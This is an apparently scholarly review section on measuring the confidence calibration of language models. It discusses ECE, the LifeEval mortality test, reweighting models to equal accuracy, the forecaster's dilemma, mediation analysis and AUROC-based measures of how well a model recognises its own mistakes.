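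### Equal scores near chance

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) tested eight Pythia base models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on MMLU's four-option questions, with five worked examples before each question. The models' developers had trained all eight on the same text in the same order. All eight scored close to chance, which made this an unplanned comparison at equal scores. The fall in their ECE with size therefore mainly reflects lower average confidence, not a better ability to distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones.

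Lower confidence is still useful on questions that can't be answered, but people don't always lower theirs. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked participants whether European or Asian children had made certain drawings, and whether certain shares would rise or fall over the next three weeks. Participants got 53% of the drawing questions and 47% of the share questions right, about what guessing would give, and they were no more accurate when they were more confident. The larger Pythia models at least lowered their confidence on questions they couldn't answer.

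More training had a similar effect. One model with 1.4 billion parameters was tested at several points during its training. Its accuracy on MMLU barely rose, but its calibration kept improving until the last point, when ECE got worse. This suggests that a model can learn to lower its confidence on exam questions before it learns to answer them, even without more parameters.

The researchers then repeated the size comparison with four other families. ECE improved steadily with size in Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and OPT, and with some exceptions in the original Llama models. Accuracy was not equal in all of these comparisons, so they support the general trend with size but not the claim that it occurs at equal scores.

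### LifeEval: a test with a limit on the score

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a test on which models with very different abilities get similar scores. A model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the person's age at death, then states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

The correct probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age for people who reach that age. For example, the chance that a 90-year-old will die at 92 is the chance of surviving ages 90 and 91 multiplied by the chance of dying at 92. The score for a guess is the sum of these chances for every age within the allowed distance.

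Suppose the death rates at ages 90, 91 and 92 were 16%, 18% and 20%. For a person who has reached 90, a guess of 91 with a margin of one year would score

0.16 + (0.84 × 0.18) + (0.84 × 0.82 × 0.20) = 0.45

The score is an exact probability, so chance results on individual questions can't raise ECE the way they do in an ordinary test with right and wrong answers.

The best possible guess also has a known score. It is high for a man who has reached 80 when the margin is 20 years, and very low for a newborn when the margin is one year. Michael and colleagues define difficulty as 1 minus this best possible score. Even a model that knew the tables perfectly could average no more than 56.8% over all 808 questions.

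Ten of the eleven models came close to this limit. The last column shows how much overconfidence rises when difficulty rises by 1. For example, a value of 0.5 means overconfidence rises by 0.05 when the best possible score drops by 10 percentage points.

| Model | Score | Mean confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
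| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.180 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 |
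| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |

Apart from Llama 3.1 8B, the models' scores differ by at most 1.5 percentage points, but their ECEs range from 0.025 to 0.267. Accuracy can account for only about 0.015 of that difference, and the rest comes from the models' stated confidence.

Claude Haiku 3 is close to the constant-confidence model in the earlier arithmetic. Its value of 0.996 in the last column means its overconfidence rose almost exactly as fast as the best possible score fell. If its own score fell at the same rate, its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

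ECE can fail to show that a model becomes more overconfident as questions get harder. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same score, the same mean confidence and fairly similar ECEs, but DeepSeek-V3's overconfidence rose about four times as fast with difficulty. On LifeEval, a model that reported 54% confidence for every question would have an ECE close to zero, even though it would be far too confident when guessing a newborn's age at death to within a year.

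On average, the models showed a clear hard-easy effect. With a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% confidence, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

### Reasoning models and chat models

Michael and colleagues class the first five models in the table as reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The average rise in overconfidence with difficulty was 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

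All the models wrote a short explanation before stating their confidence, so the difference isn't simply that chat models answered without reasoning. But reasoning training may not be the only cause, because the reasoning models were also mostly newer, and developers haven't published the sizes of many of them.

Some models may have learned the life tables during training, which would let them calculate the right confidence. Michael and colleagues had another model check every explanation for knowledge of specific values in the tables. It found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the answers from both Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and in 50% of those from o3.

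Memorised tables don't explain all the differences in calibration. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o had the same score, and almost none of their answers showed strong evidence of memorisation. Yet Sonnet 3.7 had less than half the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-4o, and its overconfidence rose much less as questions got harder. This is probably the study's cleanest equal-score comparison, but it can't show an effect of size because neither model's size is public.

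Two models with equal scores on LifeEval may still differ in their knowledge of mortality statistics. A model can score well just by guessing that most people die at around 80, but to state the right confidence, it also needs to know how widely ages at death vary. The model that knows more about this will look better calibrated. On a history question, by contrast, a model's uncertainty comes mainly from what it doesn't know. Michael and colleagues accept that results from such an unusual task may not apply to other tasks.

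### Two sizes of one model on six question sets

Llama 3.1 is the only model in the study that appears in two published sizes. Michael and colleagues also tested both sizes on five other question sets. Accuracy could vary between models on four of them, but on the fifth, HaluEval, it was fixed at the same value for every model. Each cell gives the result for the 8B model, then the 70B model.

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
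|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 69.3% → 78.6% | 86.0% → 90.6% | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| SciQ, science trivia | 91.1% → 95.4% | 94.5% → 94.7% | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| LSAT, logic puzzles | 33.7% → 38.4% | 88.8% → 89.5% | 0.57 → 0.52 |
| SAT, reading questions | 83.8% → 91.9% | 85.5% → 85.8% | 0.12 → 0.10 |
| HaluEval, judging given answers | 52.1% → 52.1% | 71.2% → 63.7% | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| LifeEval | 48.4% → 53.5% | 59.9% → 72.0% | 0.14 → 0.19 |

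The larger model had lower ECE on all four sets where accuracy could vary freely. On three of those, the two models' mean confidence differed by less than one percentage point. On the logic puzzles, for example, the larger model's accuracy was 4.7 points higher, its mean confidence was 0.7 points higher, and its ECE was about 0.05 lower. The higher accuracy is enough to explain nearly all of that difference in ECE.

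The two sets with equal or nearly equal scores gave opposite results. On HaluEval, the models read a short passage, a question and a supplied answer, then stated their confidence that the answer was correct. About half the answers were correct, and every model judged the same ones. The larger Llama model did better because it stated lower confidence.

A low ECE on HaluEval doesn't show that a model identified the false answers. The result may also depend on the prompt, which presented the answer as one the model had already given. Claude Sonnet 4 had a mean stated confidence of 95.7% and an ECE of 0.45, while the older Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.08. Perhaps Sonnet 4 was more likely to give high confidence to an answer presented as its own, although the study didn't test this.

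On LifeEval, the larger Llama model scored 5.1 points higher, but its stated confidence was 12.1 points higher, so its ECE was worse. Its confidence did change slightly more with difficulty (last column of the LifeEval table), so it looks better than the smaller model on that measure but worse on its average level of confidence.

The order reversed when Michael and colleagues kept only the answers that showed no knowledge of the life tables. The 70B model then had an ECE of 0.093 and the 8B model 0.116. But this left a different set of questions for each model, and the 70B model's were easier, with an average score of 66.3% compared with 53.5% for the 8B model's.

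The hard-easy effect could account for this reversal. The 70B model's average overconfidence on the full test was 0.185, and overconfidence fell by about 0.087 for each 10-point drop in difficulty. The model's score rose 12.8 points on the remaining questions. If those questions were easier by that much, its overconfidence should have fallen to about 0.07, and it actually fell to 0.078. The larger model probably looked better on these answers because the questions were easier, not because removing memorised answers revealed better calibration.

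### Small and large models on questions of different levels

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) sorted four-option questions in physics, chemistry and biology by educational level. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions came from GPQA.

Llama 3 70B showed a strong hard-easy effect when researchers asked it only for an answer and a confidence. It got 90.0% of the high-school biology questions right, with an ECE of 0.021, but only 30.6% of the expert chemistry questions, with an ECE of 0.507. Accuracy was therefore 59 percentage points lower on the chemistry questions. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level on those questions, its mean confidence was about 81%, only about 7 to 11 points lower than on high-school biology.

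School level was a poor guide to how difficult questions were for Llama 3 70B, which got 90.0% on college biology but only 60.0% on high-school physics. Comparing the college average with the high-school average would therefore mix subjects that were easy for the model with ones that were hard.

The expert physics questions come closest to comparing model sizes at equal scores, because Llama 3 8B and 70B both got about a third of them right. Xu and colleagues tried several ways of asking for confidence. In the "top guesses" method, the model lists several possible answers and gives a probability for each. In the quiz method, it answers ten questions and then estimates how many it got right. In their own method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, the model estimates how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, and answers them separately.

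| Method | 8B accuracy | 70B accuracy | 8B ECE | 70B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with confidence | 32.2% | 35.0% | 0.499 | 0.470 |
| Top guesses | 28.3% | 36.1% | 0.435 | 0.264 |
| Quiz | 34.4% | 35.6% | 0.467 | 0.456 |
| Estimate without answering | 33.9% | 34.4% | 0.194 | 0.167 |

When the models gave an answer with a confidence, the 70B model was right 2.8 percentage points more often than the 8B model, and its ECE was 0.029 lower. The difference in accuracy explains almost all of the difference in ECE, since the 8B model's mean confidence was 82.1% and the 70B model's was at most 82.0%. Having almost nine times as many parameters made very little difference to accuracy or confidence on these questions.

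With the top guesses method, the larger model was better calibrated by more than its higher accuracy can explain. Its ECE was 0.171 lower, while its accuracy was only 7.8 points higher. Its mean confidence was at most 62.5%, compared with 71.2% for the smaller model, so it must have lowered its confidence more when asked to consider alternatives. The effect of size therefore depends on how the models are asked for their confidence, as in the earlier comparisons of stated confidence.

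These scores aren't far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the larger model's advantage with top guesses may again come only from its lower average confidence.

Answer-Free Confidence Estimation shows why researchers should report results at each level of difficulty. Compared with asking for an answer and a confidence together, the method reduced Llama 3 70B's ECE on expert chemistry from 0.507 to 0.222, but raised it from 0.014 to 0.171 on college biology, which was easy for the model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may cause underconfidence on easy questions. The improvement on hard questions may therefore come largely from lowering confidence everywhere. However, GPT-4o's confidence did follow difficulty more closely with this method, while that of Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet remained fairly flat.

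### Size trends on standard and hard tasks

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) examined how the gap between confidence and accuracy changes with model size on standard and hard tasks. They tested twelve models, the smallest with 3 billion parameters, on 38 tasks. The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, and the hard ones from benchmarks that still challenged the best models.

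After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. It also rated, among other things, how much effort the task took and how well its abilities suited the task. The researchers converted these ratings into estimated chances of success, treating low effort as a sign that the answer was likely to be right. This conversion is a simplification, since a confidence rating of 7 out of 10 isn't necessarily an estimate of 70%.

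The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank as models got larger on the standard tasks, but it remained large on the hard tasks even for the largest models. Six of the models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, got between 26.6% and 52.4% of the hard questions right.

The pattern would be much the same if confidence did not change with model size. If models of all sizes reported 90% confidence, for example, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 85% on the standard tasks would cut the gap to 0.05, while a rise from 10% to 40% on the hard tasks would still leave a gap of 0.50.

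Bhattacharyya and colleagues provide some further support for this explanation. They found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between model size and average confidence, so the larger models' better calibration seems to have come mostly from their higher accuracy. But the models came from several developers and were trained differently, which could have hidden an effect of size on confidence.

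The effort ratings changed more consistently. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, so the success estimates based on effort rose with size. The gap between these estimates and accuracy was smaller than for confidence and changed less with size. A self-assessment that reflects a model's ability should rise as the model gets more answers right, and the effort-based estimates came closer to doing this. This suggests that a study measuring only stated confidence could miss information that the same model gives in another form, such as effort ratings.

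### What matching on difficulty requires

Calibration within each level of difficulty is a stricter standard than calibration overall. Suppose a test has equal numbers of hard and easy questions, and a model reports 0.7 confidence on every one. If it has a 50% chance of answering each hard question correctly and a 90% chance on each easy one, its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero. But it is overconfident by 0.2 on the hard questions and underconfident by 0.2 on the easy ones.

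This model is well calibrated by the ordinary definition. To be well calibrated within both groups, it would also have to recognise which questions were hard. A large model that was better calibrated than a small one within each group might therefore be better at judging difficulty, even if the two were equally well calibrated overall.

Whether we should expect a model to recognise difficulty depends on the test. In LifeEval, the question includes the person's age and the allowed margin, so a model has the information it needs to judge difficulty. With trivia questions, difficulty may be measured by the share of other models that answered correctly, and a question that most of them get wrong can look ordinary. Even a careful model will show a hard-easy effect if it can't tell such questions from easy ones.

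Good calibration at each level of difficulty doesn't prove that a model can identify its own mistakes, either. Suppose the model in the example reports 0.5 for the hard questions and 0.9 for the easy ones. It is now perfectly calibrated in both groups, and its overall AUROC is about 0.74. Within each group, its AUROC is still 0.5, because it gives the same confidence to right and wrong answers. The overall AUROC is higher only because the model reports lower confidence on the hard questions, where it makes more mistakes.

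Sorting questions by difficulty doesn't make two models' scores equal. A large model will usually get more questions right than a small one at each level of difficulty, so accuracy can still affect the comparison within each group. To equalise the scores, researchers have to give the large model harder questions, much as Lichtenstein and colleagues chose different questions for graduate students and undergraduates.

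Choosing questions based on a model's past answers can also bias the measurement of its calibration. Suppose researchers want a set on which the large model scores 60%, and they pick questions on which it previously scored that low. Some of its wrong answers will have been bad luck, so on a second attempt it may score 64%. If the researchers used the original answers, they would overestimate its overconfidence by 4 percentage points. They can avoid this by choosing the questions from one set of responses and measuring calibration on another.

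Comparing models at equal scores or equal question difficulty requires a lot of data. In an early study, Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who said 0.2 when the true chance was 0.35, and 0.8 when it was 0.7. On a test of 100 questions, this person could appear perfectly calibrated as often as half the time. Dividing the questions by difficulty leaves fewer in each group. With 200 questions in four equal groups, a perfectly calibrated model that reported 0.5 for every question would have an average gap of about 0.06 between confidence and accuracy in each group by chance. This is larger than many of the differences between small and large models.

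## Whether correct answers are the right thing to match on

Yang and colleagues equalize two models' accuracy in two ways. They weight the more accurate model's right and wrong answers differently until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's, or they keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Both methods weight or select answers by whether they were correct, which can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated.

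### A calibrated model after reweighting

Suppose model A reports a confidence of 0.9 on half its answers and 0.7 on the rest, while model B reports 0.7 on half and 0.5 on the rest. If both are right at exactly those rates, A's accuracy is 0.8 and B's is 0.6, but both have an ECE of 0.

To lower A's accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6, each right answer gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. The table gives shares of all of A's answers.

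| A's confidence | Right | Wrong | Right, reweighted | Wrong, reweighted | Accuracy, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.3375 | 0.10 | 0.771 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.2625 | 0.30 | 0.467 |

A now looks overconfident by 0.129 in the first group and 0.233 in the second. The groups have weights of 0.4375 and 0.5625, so A's ECE is 0.1875. B's ECE is still 0, so B appears much better calibrated.

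If we instead raise B's accuracy to 0.8, its right answers get a weight of 4/3 and its wrong ones 1/2. B then looks underconfident, with an ECE of 0.192, while A's ECE stays at 0. The model with the better (lower) Brier score also changes. At an accuracy of 0.6, the score is 0.255 for A and 0.230 for B, but at 0.8 it is 0.150 for A and 0.193 for B. Whichever model we reweight comes out worse. Yang and colleagues reweight the more accurate model, so their method usually penalizes the larger one.

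The size of the penalty follows from the earlier algebra. Let μ1 and μ0 again be mean confidence on right and wrong answers. Lowering a calibrated model's accuracy from a to t by reweighting lowers its mean confidence by only (a − t)(μ1 − μ0), which leaves

ECE = (a − t)(1 − μ1 + μ0)

For A, μ1 is 0.8125 and μ0 is 0.75, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.9375 = 0.1875. The penalty is close to the whole accuracy gap unless the model is much more confident when right than when wrong.

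### Calibrated models on shared outcomes

Keeping only shared outcomes has a less predictable effect. Suppose two calibrated models make independent errors, and each always reports a confidence equal to its own accuracy.

| Accuracy of the two models | Both right | Both wrong | Accuracy on kept questions | Stronger model's ECE | Weaker model's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.857 | 0.057 | 0.257 |
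| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.143 | 0.257 | 0.057 |

When both models are usually right, the kept questions are easier than the full test, and the stronger model looks better calibrated because its confidence is high. When both are usually wrong, the kept questions are harder, and the weaker model looks better calibrated. All six ECEs would be 0 on the full test.

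Real models share many of their errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't reverse it. If the stronger model in the first row correctly answers every question that the weaker one does, accuracy on the kept questions is 0.75, and the ECEs are 0.05 and 0.15. Under the same assumption, the ECEs in the last row are 0.15 and 0.05.

The results of Yang and colleagues include a case like the last row. On 200 reasoning problems from the LiveBench benchmark, Qwen2.5 7B was right 17.0% of the time and the 72B model 36.5%. Matching kept the 133 problems on which they had the same outcome, 20 that both got right and 113 that both got wrong. Accuracy on these problems was therefore 15.0% for both models, so matching lowered the larger model's accuracy by 21.5 percentage points and the smaller one's by only 2.

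### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting imitates a test on which model A makes more mistakes but has the same distribution of confidence on its right answers, and the same distribution on its wrong answers, as before. If accuracy had fallen because the questions were harder, a calibrated model would also have lowered its confidence. On a harder test, A might report 0.7 on half its answers and 0.5 on the rest, and be right at those rates, which would make its results identical to B's.

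Reweighting imitates what statisticians call *label shift*, in which the shares of the outcomes change but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* that even a perfect predictor loses its calibration after such a shift. They start with two equally common classes and a predictor that gives the exact probability of each, then make one class four times as common as the other. Far more than half of the cases to which the predictor gives a probability near 0.5 now belong to the more common class.

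Bayes' rule corrects for the reweighting by multiplying the odds of each prediction by the ratio of the two weights, which for model A is 0.75/2 = 0.375. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3.375 to 1, or a probability of 0.771. To stay calibrated after reweighting, A would have had to report 0.771 instead of 0.9 and 0.467 instead of 0.7. The questions were the same, so A's input contained no information about the change.

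The method is sound where its assumption holds. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of reweighting to estimate a model's calibration error on new data, and the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that the assumption fits many medical settings, because a disease causes its symptoms. A disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same.

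With language models, causation usually runs the other way, because a question's difficulty helps determine whether the answer is correct. A fall in accuracy normally means that the questions have changed, and a model can respond to that change. Label shift is a better description when someone removes questions because a model answered them correctly, as Humanity's Last Exam did with several leading models. For those models, the remaining mistakes may closely resemble the ones they made before the removal.

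### The forecaster's dilemma

Researchers who evaluate forecasts of rare events met the same problem earlier. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) notes that the public tends to judge forecasters only after a disaster, when the forecaster who always predicts disaster looks best. In the paper's simulation, three forecasters predict a quantity that varies around a changing average. One knows the current average and predicts it. The "extremist" also knows it but adds 2.5 to every prediction. The third always predicts the long-run average of 0.

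| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the current average | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Lerch and colleagues show that this problem extends beyond absolute error, because multiplying any proper scoring rule by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. A forecaster can then get a better expected score by reporting something other than the true probability. Under the weights used for model A, an answer with a 90% chance of being right gets its best expected Brier score when the reported confidence is 77.1%.

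The dilemma is weaker when outcomes are easy to predict. In the simulation, the honest forecaster scores best even on extreme outcomes if the current average largely determines the outcome. Under the formula, the penalty for calibrated models likewise approaches zero as their confidence approaches 1 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives an example from supermarkets. Predicted average sales are always above zero, so the forecast was too high for every item that sold nothing on a given day, even if all the forecasts were calibrated. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast and comparing each group's average outcome with the forecast, as ordinary ECE does.

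Any confidence above 0 looks too high once an answer is known to be wrong. Model A is perfectly calibrated, yet its mean confidence on its wrong answers is 0.75, compared with 0.575 for model B. Yang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may have a more severe form of overconfidence if it is more confident on the questions both models get wrong. That can be true, but a calibrated model that is usually right also tends to be more confident in its mistakes than a calibrated model that is often wrong.

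### When reweighting gives the right verdict

None of this helps a model whose confidence never changes. Suppose two models report 0.9 confidence on every question and are right 80% and 60% of the time. Their raw ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30, and after reweighting both are 0.30. The stronger model would also have an ECE of 0.30 on questions hard enough to lower its accuracy to 60%, because it would still report 0.9.

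Some of the models that Yang and colleagues tested were close to this case. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 7B had an accuracy of 49.0% and an ECE of 0.448 for stated confidence, while Qwen2.5 72B had 71.6% and 0.230. If both were overconfident at every level, their mean confidences were almost the same, at 0.938 and 0.946. Reweighting the larger model's answers so that 49.0% were correct raised its ECE to 0.436, only 0.012 below the smaller model's. The raw advantage of 0.218 therefore came almost entirely from accuracy, and it would be wrong to call the larger model's confidence much better.

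The calibrated models A and B are a poor guide to models like these. The objection matters more when a model's confidence falls on hard questions, as the reasoning models' confidence did in LifeEval. Reweighting would probably exaggerate such models' errors much more.

### How much of a reversal the penalty could explain

The scores that Yang and colleagues published allow a rough check on the ranking reversals they found. Suppose that on harder questions a large model's mean confidence fell as fast as its accuracy, so that its ECE stayed equal to its raw ECE. None of the rise in ECE caused by reweighting would then reflect worse calibration.

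The table applies this to seven comparisons in which the larger model had the lower ECE before reweighting but the higher ECE after it. (TriviaQA is a set of open-ended trivia questions.) The last column shows how much of the rise would have to be undeserved for the two models to tie.

| Questions, confidence method and models | Accuracy, small and large | Small model's ECE | Large model's ECE, raw → reweighted | Share needed for a tie |
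|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, stated, Qwen2.5 | 41.4%, 71.7% | 0.328 | 0.206 → 0.400 | 37% |
| TriviaQA, P(True), Qwen2.5 | 41.4%, 71.7% | 0.259 | 0.174 → 0.325 | 44% |
| TriviaQA, P(True), Llama 3.1 | 59.9%, 79.1% | 0.250 | 0.156 → 0.298 | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond, P(True), Llama 3.1 | 18.7%, 39.9% | 0.404 | 0.373 → 0.520 | 79% |
| LiveBench, P(True), Qwen2.5 | 17.0%, 36.5% | 0.614 | 0.543 → 0.716 | 59% |
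| MMLU-Pro, self-consistency, Qwen2.5 | 49.0%, 71.6% | 0.136 | 0.063 → 0.194 | 44% |
| MMLU-Pro, self-consistency, Llama 3.1 | 31.6%, 57.6% | 0.068 | 0.050 → 0.158 | 83% |

The share must be below 100% in every row, because the small model's ECE lies between the large model's two scores. The penalty could therefore explain any of these reversals. Whether it does depends on how confident the large model would be on harder questions, which the original test doesn't measure.

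In the first row, Qwen2.5 72B's mean confidence was 0.923 before reweighting and 0.814 after it, if the model was overconfident at every level. A tie would require 0.742, so its confidence would have to fall by about 6 percentage points for every 10-point fall in accuracy, while reweighting assumes a fall of 3.6. There is some reason to doubt so steep a fall. The stated confidence of another large model, Llama 3 70B, fell by less than 2 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy between easy and expert science questions. If Qwen2.5 72B behaves similarly, its reversal on TriviaQA is real.

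The reversals in the last two rows are less convincing. The larger models had raw ECEs of only 0.063 and 0.050, and reweighting added about two-thirds of their final error. These rows are the most like model A. Less than half of the rise would have to be undeserved for the Qwen2.5 reversal to disappear, compared with 83% for the Llama reversal, which is harder to dismiss.

The table leaves out a third family that Yang and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, because its reweighted scores don't seem to compare the 20B and 120B models at equal accuracy. The scores are identical to those from a separate comparison between low and high reasoning effort. On MMLU-Pro, for example, that comparison reweighted the 20B model to 74.8% accuracy and the 120B model to 85.2%.

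### Accuracy as a mediator

Yang and colleagues justify reweighting by calling accuracy a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and its effect. In a drug study, age is a confounder if older patients are more likely to take the drug and also more likely to die. Comparing patients of the same age removes the bias from age.

Accuracy doesn't influence a model's size, though. Size influences accuracy, and accuracy influences ECE, which makes accuracy a *mediator*, a step on the path from cause to effect. Yang and colleagues use this description themselves when they suggest that better answers "mediated" some of the calibration gains from letting a model think before answering. (The analogy with medicine is imperfect, because accuracy is also part of the formula for ECE.)

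Adjusting for a mediator changes what a study measures. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data on education and breast cancer. In the simulation, education lowered the risk of cancer by reducing smoking but raised it in other ways. In total, higher education increased the risk by 2 percentage points. After adjustment for smoking, the increase was 13 points, because the adjustment removed education's protective effect through smoking.

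They show that adjusting for a mediator can reverse the sign of an effect when the effect through the mediator is opposite to, and larger than, the effect through the other paths. Ranking reversals can arise this way. In the TriviaQA example with stated confidence, moving from Qwen2.5 7B to 72B raised accuracy by 0.303, which reduced overconfidence, but also raised mean confidence by about 0.181, which increased it. Overall, ECE fell by 0.122. With accuracy held at the smaller model's level, the larger model's ECE was 0.072 higher.

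The second number estimates a *controlled direct effect*, which *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines as the change in an outcome when the cause changes and the other variables in the model stay fixed. This effect can depend on the level at which the mediator is fixed, as *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) points out, so a result at one matched accuracy may not hold at another. For example, model B has a better Brier score than model A at an accuracy of 0.6 but a worse one at 0.8.

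Someone choosing between the two Qwen2.5 models for ordinary trivia questions needs the total effect. The larger model's stated confidence is closer to its accuracy on those questions, and it doesn't matter to the user that this is because the model is more accurate. A researcher who wants to know whether larger models are better at setting their confidence needs the direct effect. But reweighting estimates that effect correctly only if the larger model's confidence on right and wrong answers would stay the same if its accuracy fell to the smaller model's.

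### A design that doesn't select on the models' own answers

Researchers could avoid the problem by lowering the stronger model's accuracy with harder questions instead of giving its mistakes extra weight. They would first measure each question's difficulty with a panel of other models, for example by the share that answer it correctly. They would then use a trial set to measure how often each compared model is right at each difficulty level, and choose a mix of levels that should give both models the same accuracy. Finally, they would draw new questions at random from those levels and measure accuracy and confidence only on the new answers.

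Such a test could distinguish models that reweighting can't. Suppose two large models each answer 80% of medium questions and 50% of hard ones correctly. On a test of medium questions, both report 0.8 every time, so both have an ECE of 0, and reweighting the results to 60% accuracy gives both an ECE of 0.2. A new test with one-third medium and two-thirds hard questions also brings their accuracy to 60%. One model lowers its confidence to 0.5 on the hard questions and remains perfectly calibrated, while the other still reports 0.8 and is overconfident by 0.2 on average.

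The results should include signed overconfidence as well as ECE. After reweighting, model A was overconfident by 0.1875 and model B underconfident by 0.192, but their ECEs were almost the same. The sign would also show whether a larger model did better on hard questions by correcting overconfidence or by becoming too cautious.

Repeating the test at accuracies of 40%, 60% and 80% would show whether the ranking depends on the level chosen. Each test would need many questions, because even with 1,000 new questions per model and accuracy near 60%, a difference in overconfidence of up to about 0.04 between two models could easily be chance. The two models would also answer different questions, so the panel's difficulty levels should be matched within each subject and question format.

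## Confidence measures designed to take accuracy out

Researchers can measure confidence informativeness, or how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, instead of making two models equally accurate. This measure doesn't depend on whether average confidence matches accuracy. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives an example with two models. The first always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0. The second is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is much worse, at (0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.60) = 0.16, but its confidence can be used to pick out every mistake, which is impossible with the first model because its confidence never changes.

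Larger models could therefore become better at recognising their mistakes even if their ECE improved only because their accuracy did. Psychologists who study *metacognition*, people's knowledge of their own knowledge, have developed several measures of how well people recognise their own mistakes. Some try to correct for how well a person does on the task.

### The area under the ROC curve

AUROC is the area under the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. Suppose a model gives three right answers, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.5. To draw the curve, we accept only answers above a confidence threshold, then gradually lower the threshold.

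| Lowest confidence accepted | Share of right answers accepted | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The curve plots the share of right answers against the share of wrong ones. The area under it is (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1) = 5/6, or 0.83. We get the same number by comparing each right answer with each wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, all except the right answer at 0.6 and the wrong one at 0.7.

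AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all five would leave it at 0.83. Counting every wrong answer twice wouldn't change it either, so the reweighting Yang and colleagues used to equalize accuracy has no effect on it. On real tests, AUROC usually still depends on accuracy, even though these properties make it look independent.

### Lucky guesses

Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, explains that even someone who judges their own knowledge perfectly can't tell which of their guesses will be right. Someone who guesses more often will therefore have a lower AUROC.

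Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, describe two students who take a ten-question test with four options per question. One knows two answers, the other knows six, and both can tell exactly when they are guessing. With average luck, the weaker student guesses two more correctly and scores 4 out of 10, while the stronger student guesses one more and scores 7. If they report high confidence when they know the answer and low confidence when they guess, their AUROCs are 0.75 and 0.93. The stronger student seems to have better self-knowledge only because fewer of that student's right answers were lucky guesses.

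Vuorre and Metcalfe tested this on 100 people, who answered 120 general-knowledge questions either by choosing between two options or by typing an answer. With two options, confidence separated right from wrong answers about half as well as it did with typed answers, and it separated them better for people with higher scores (correlation 0.28). With typed answers, that correlation was only 0.12, which could be chance.

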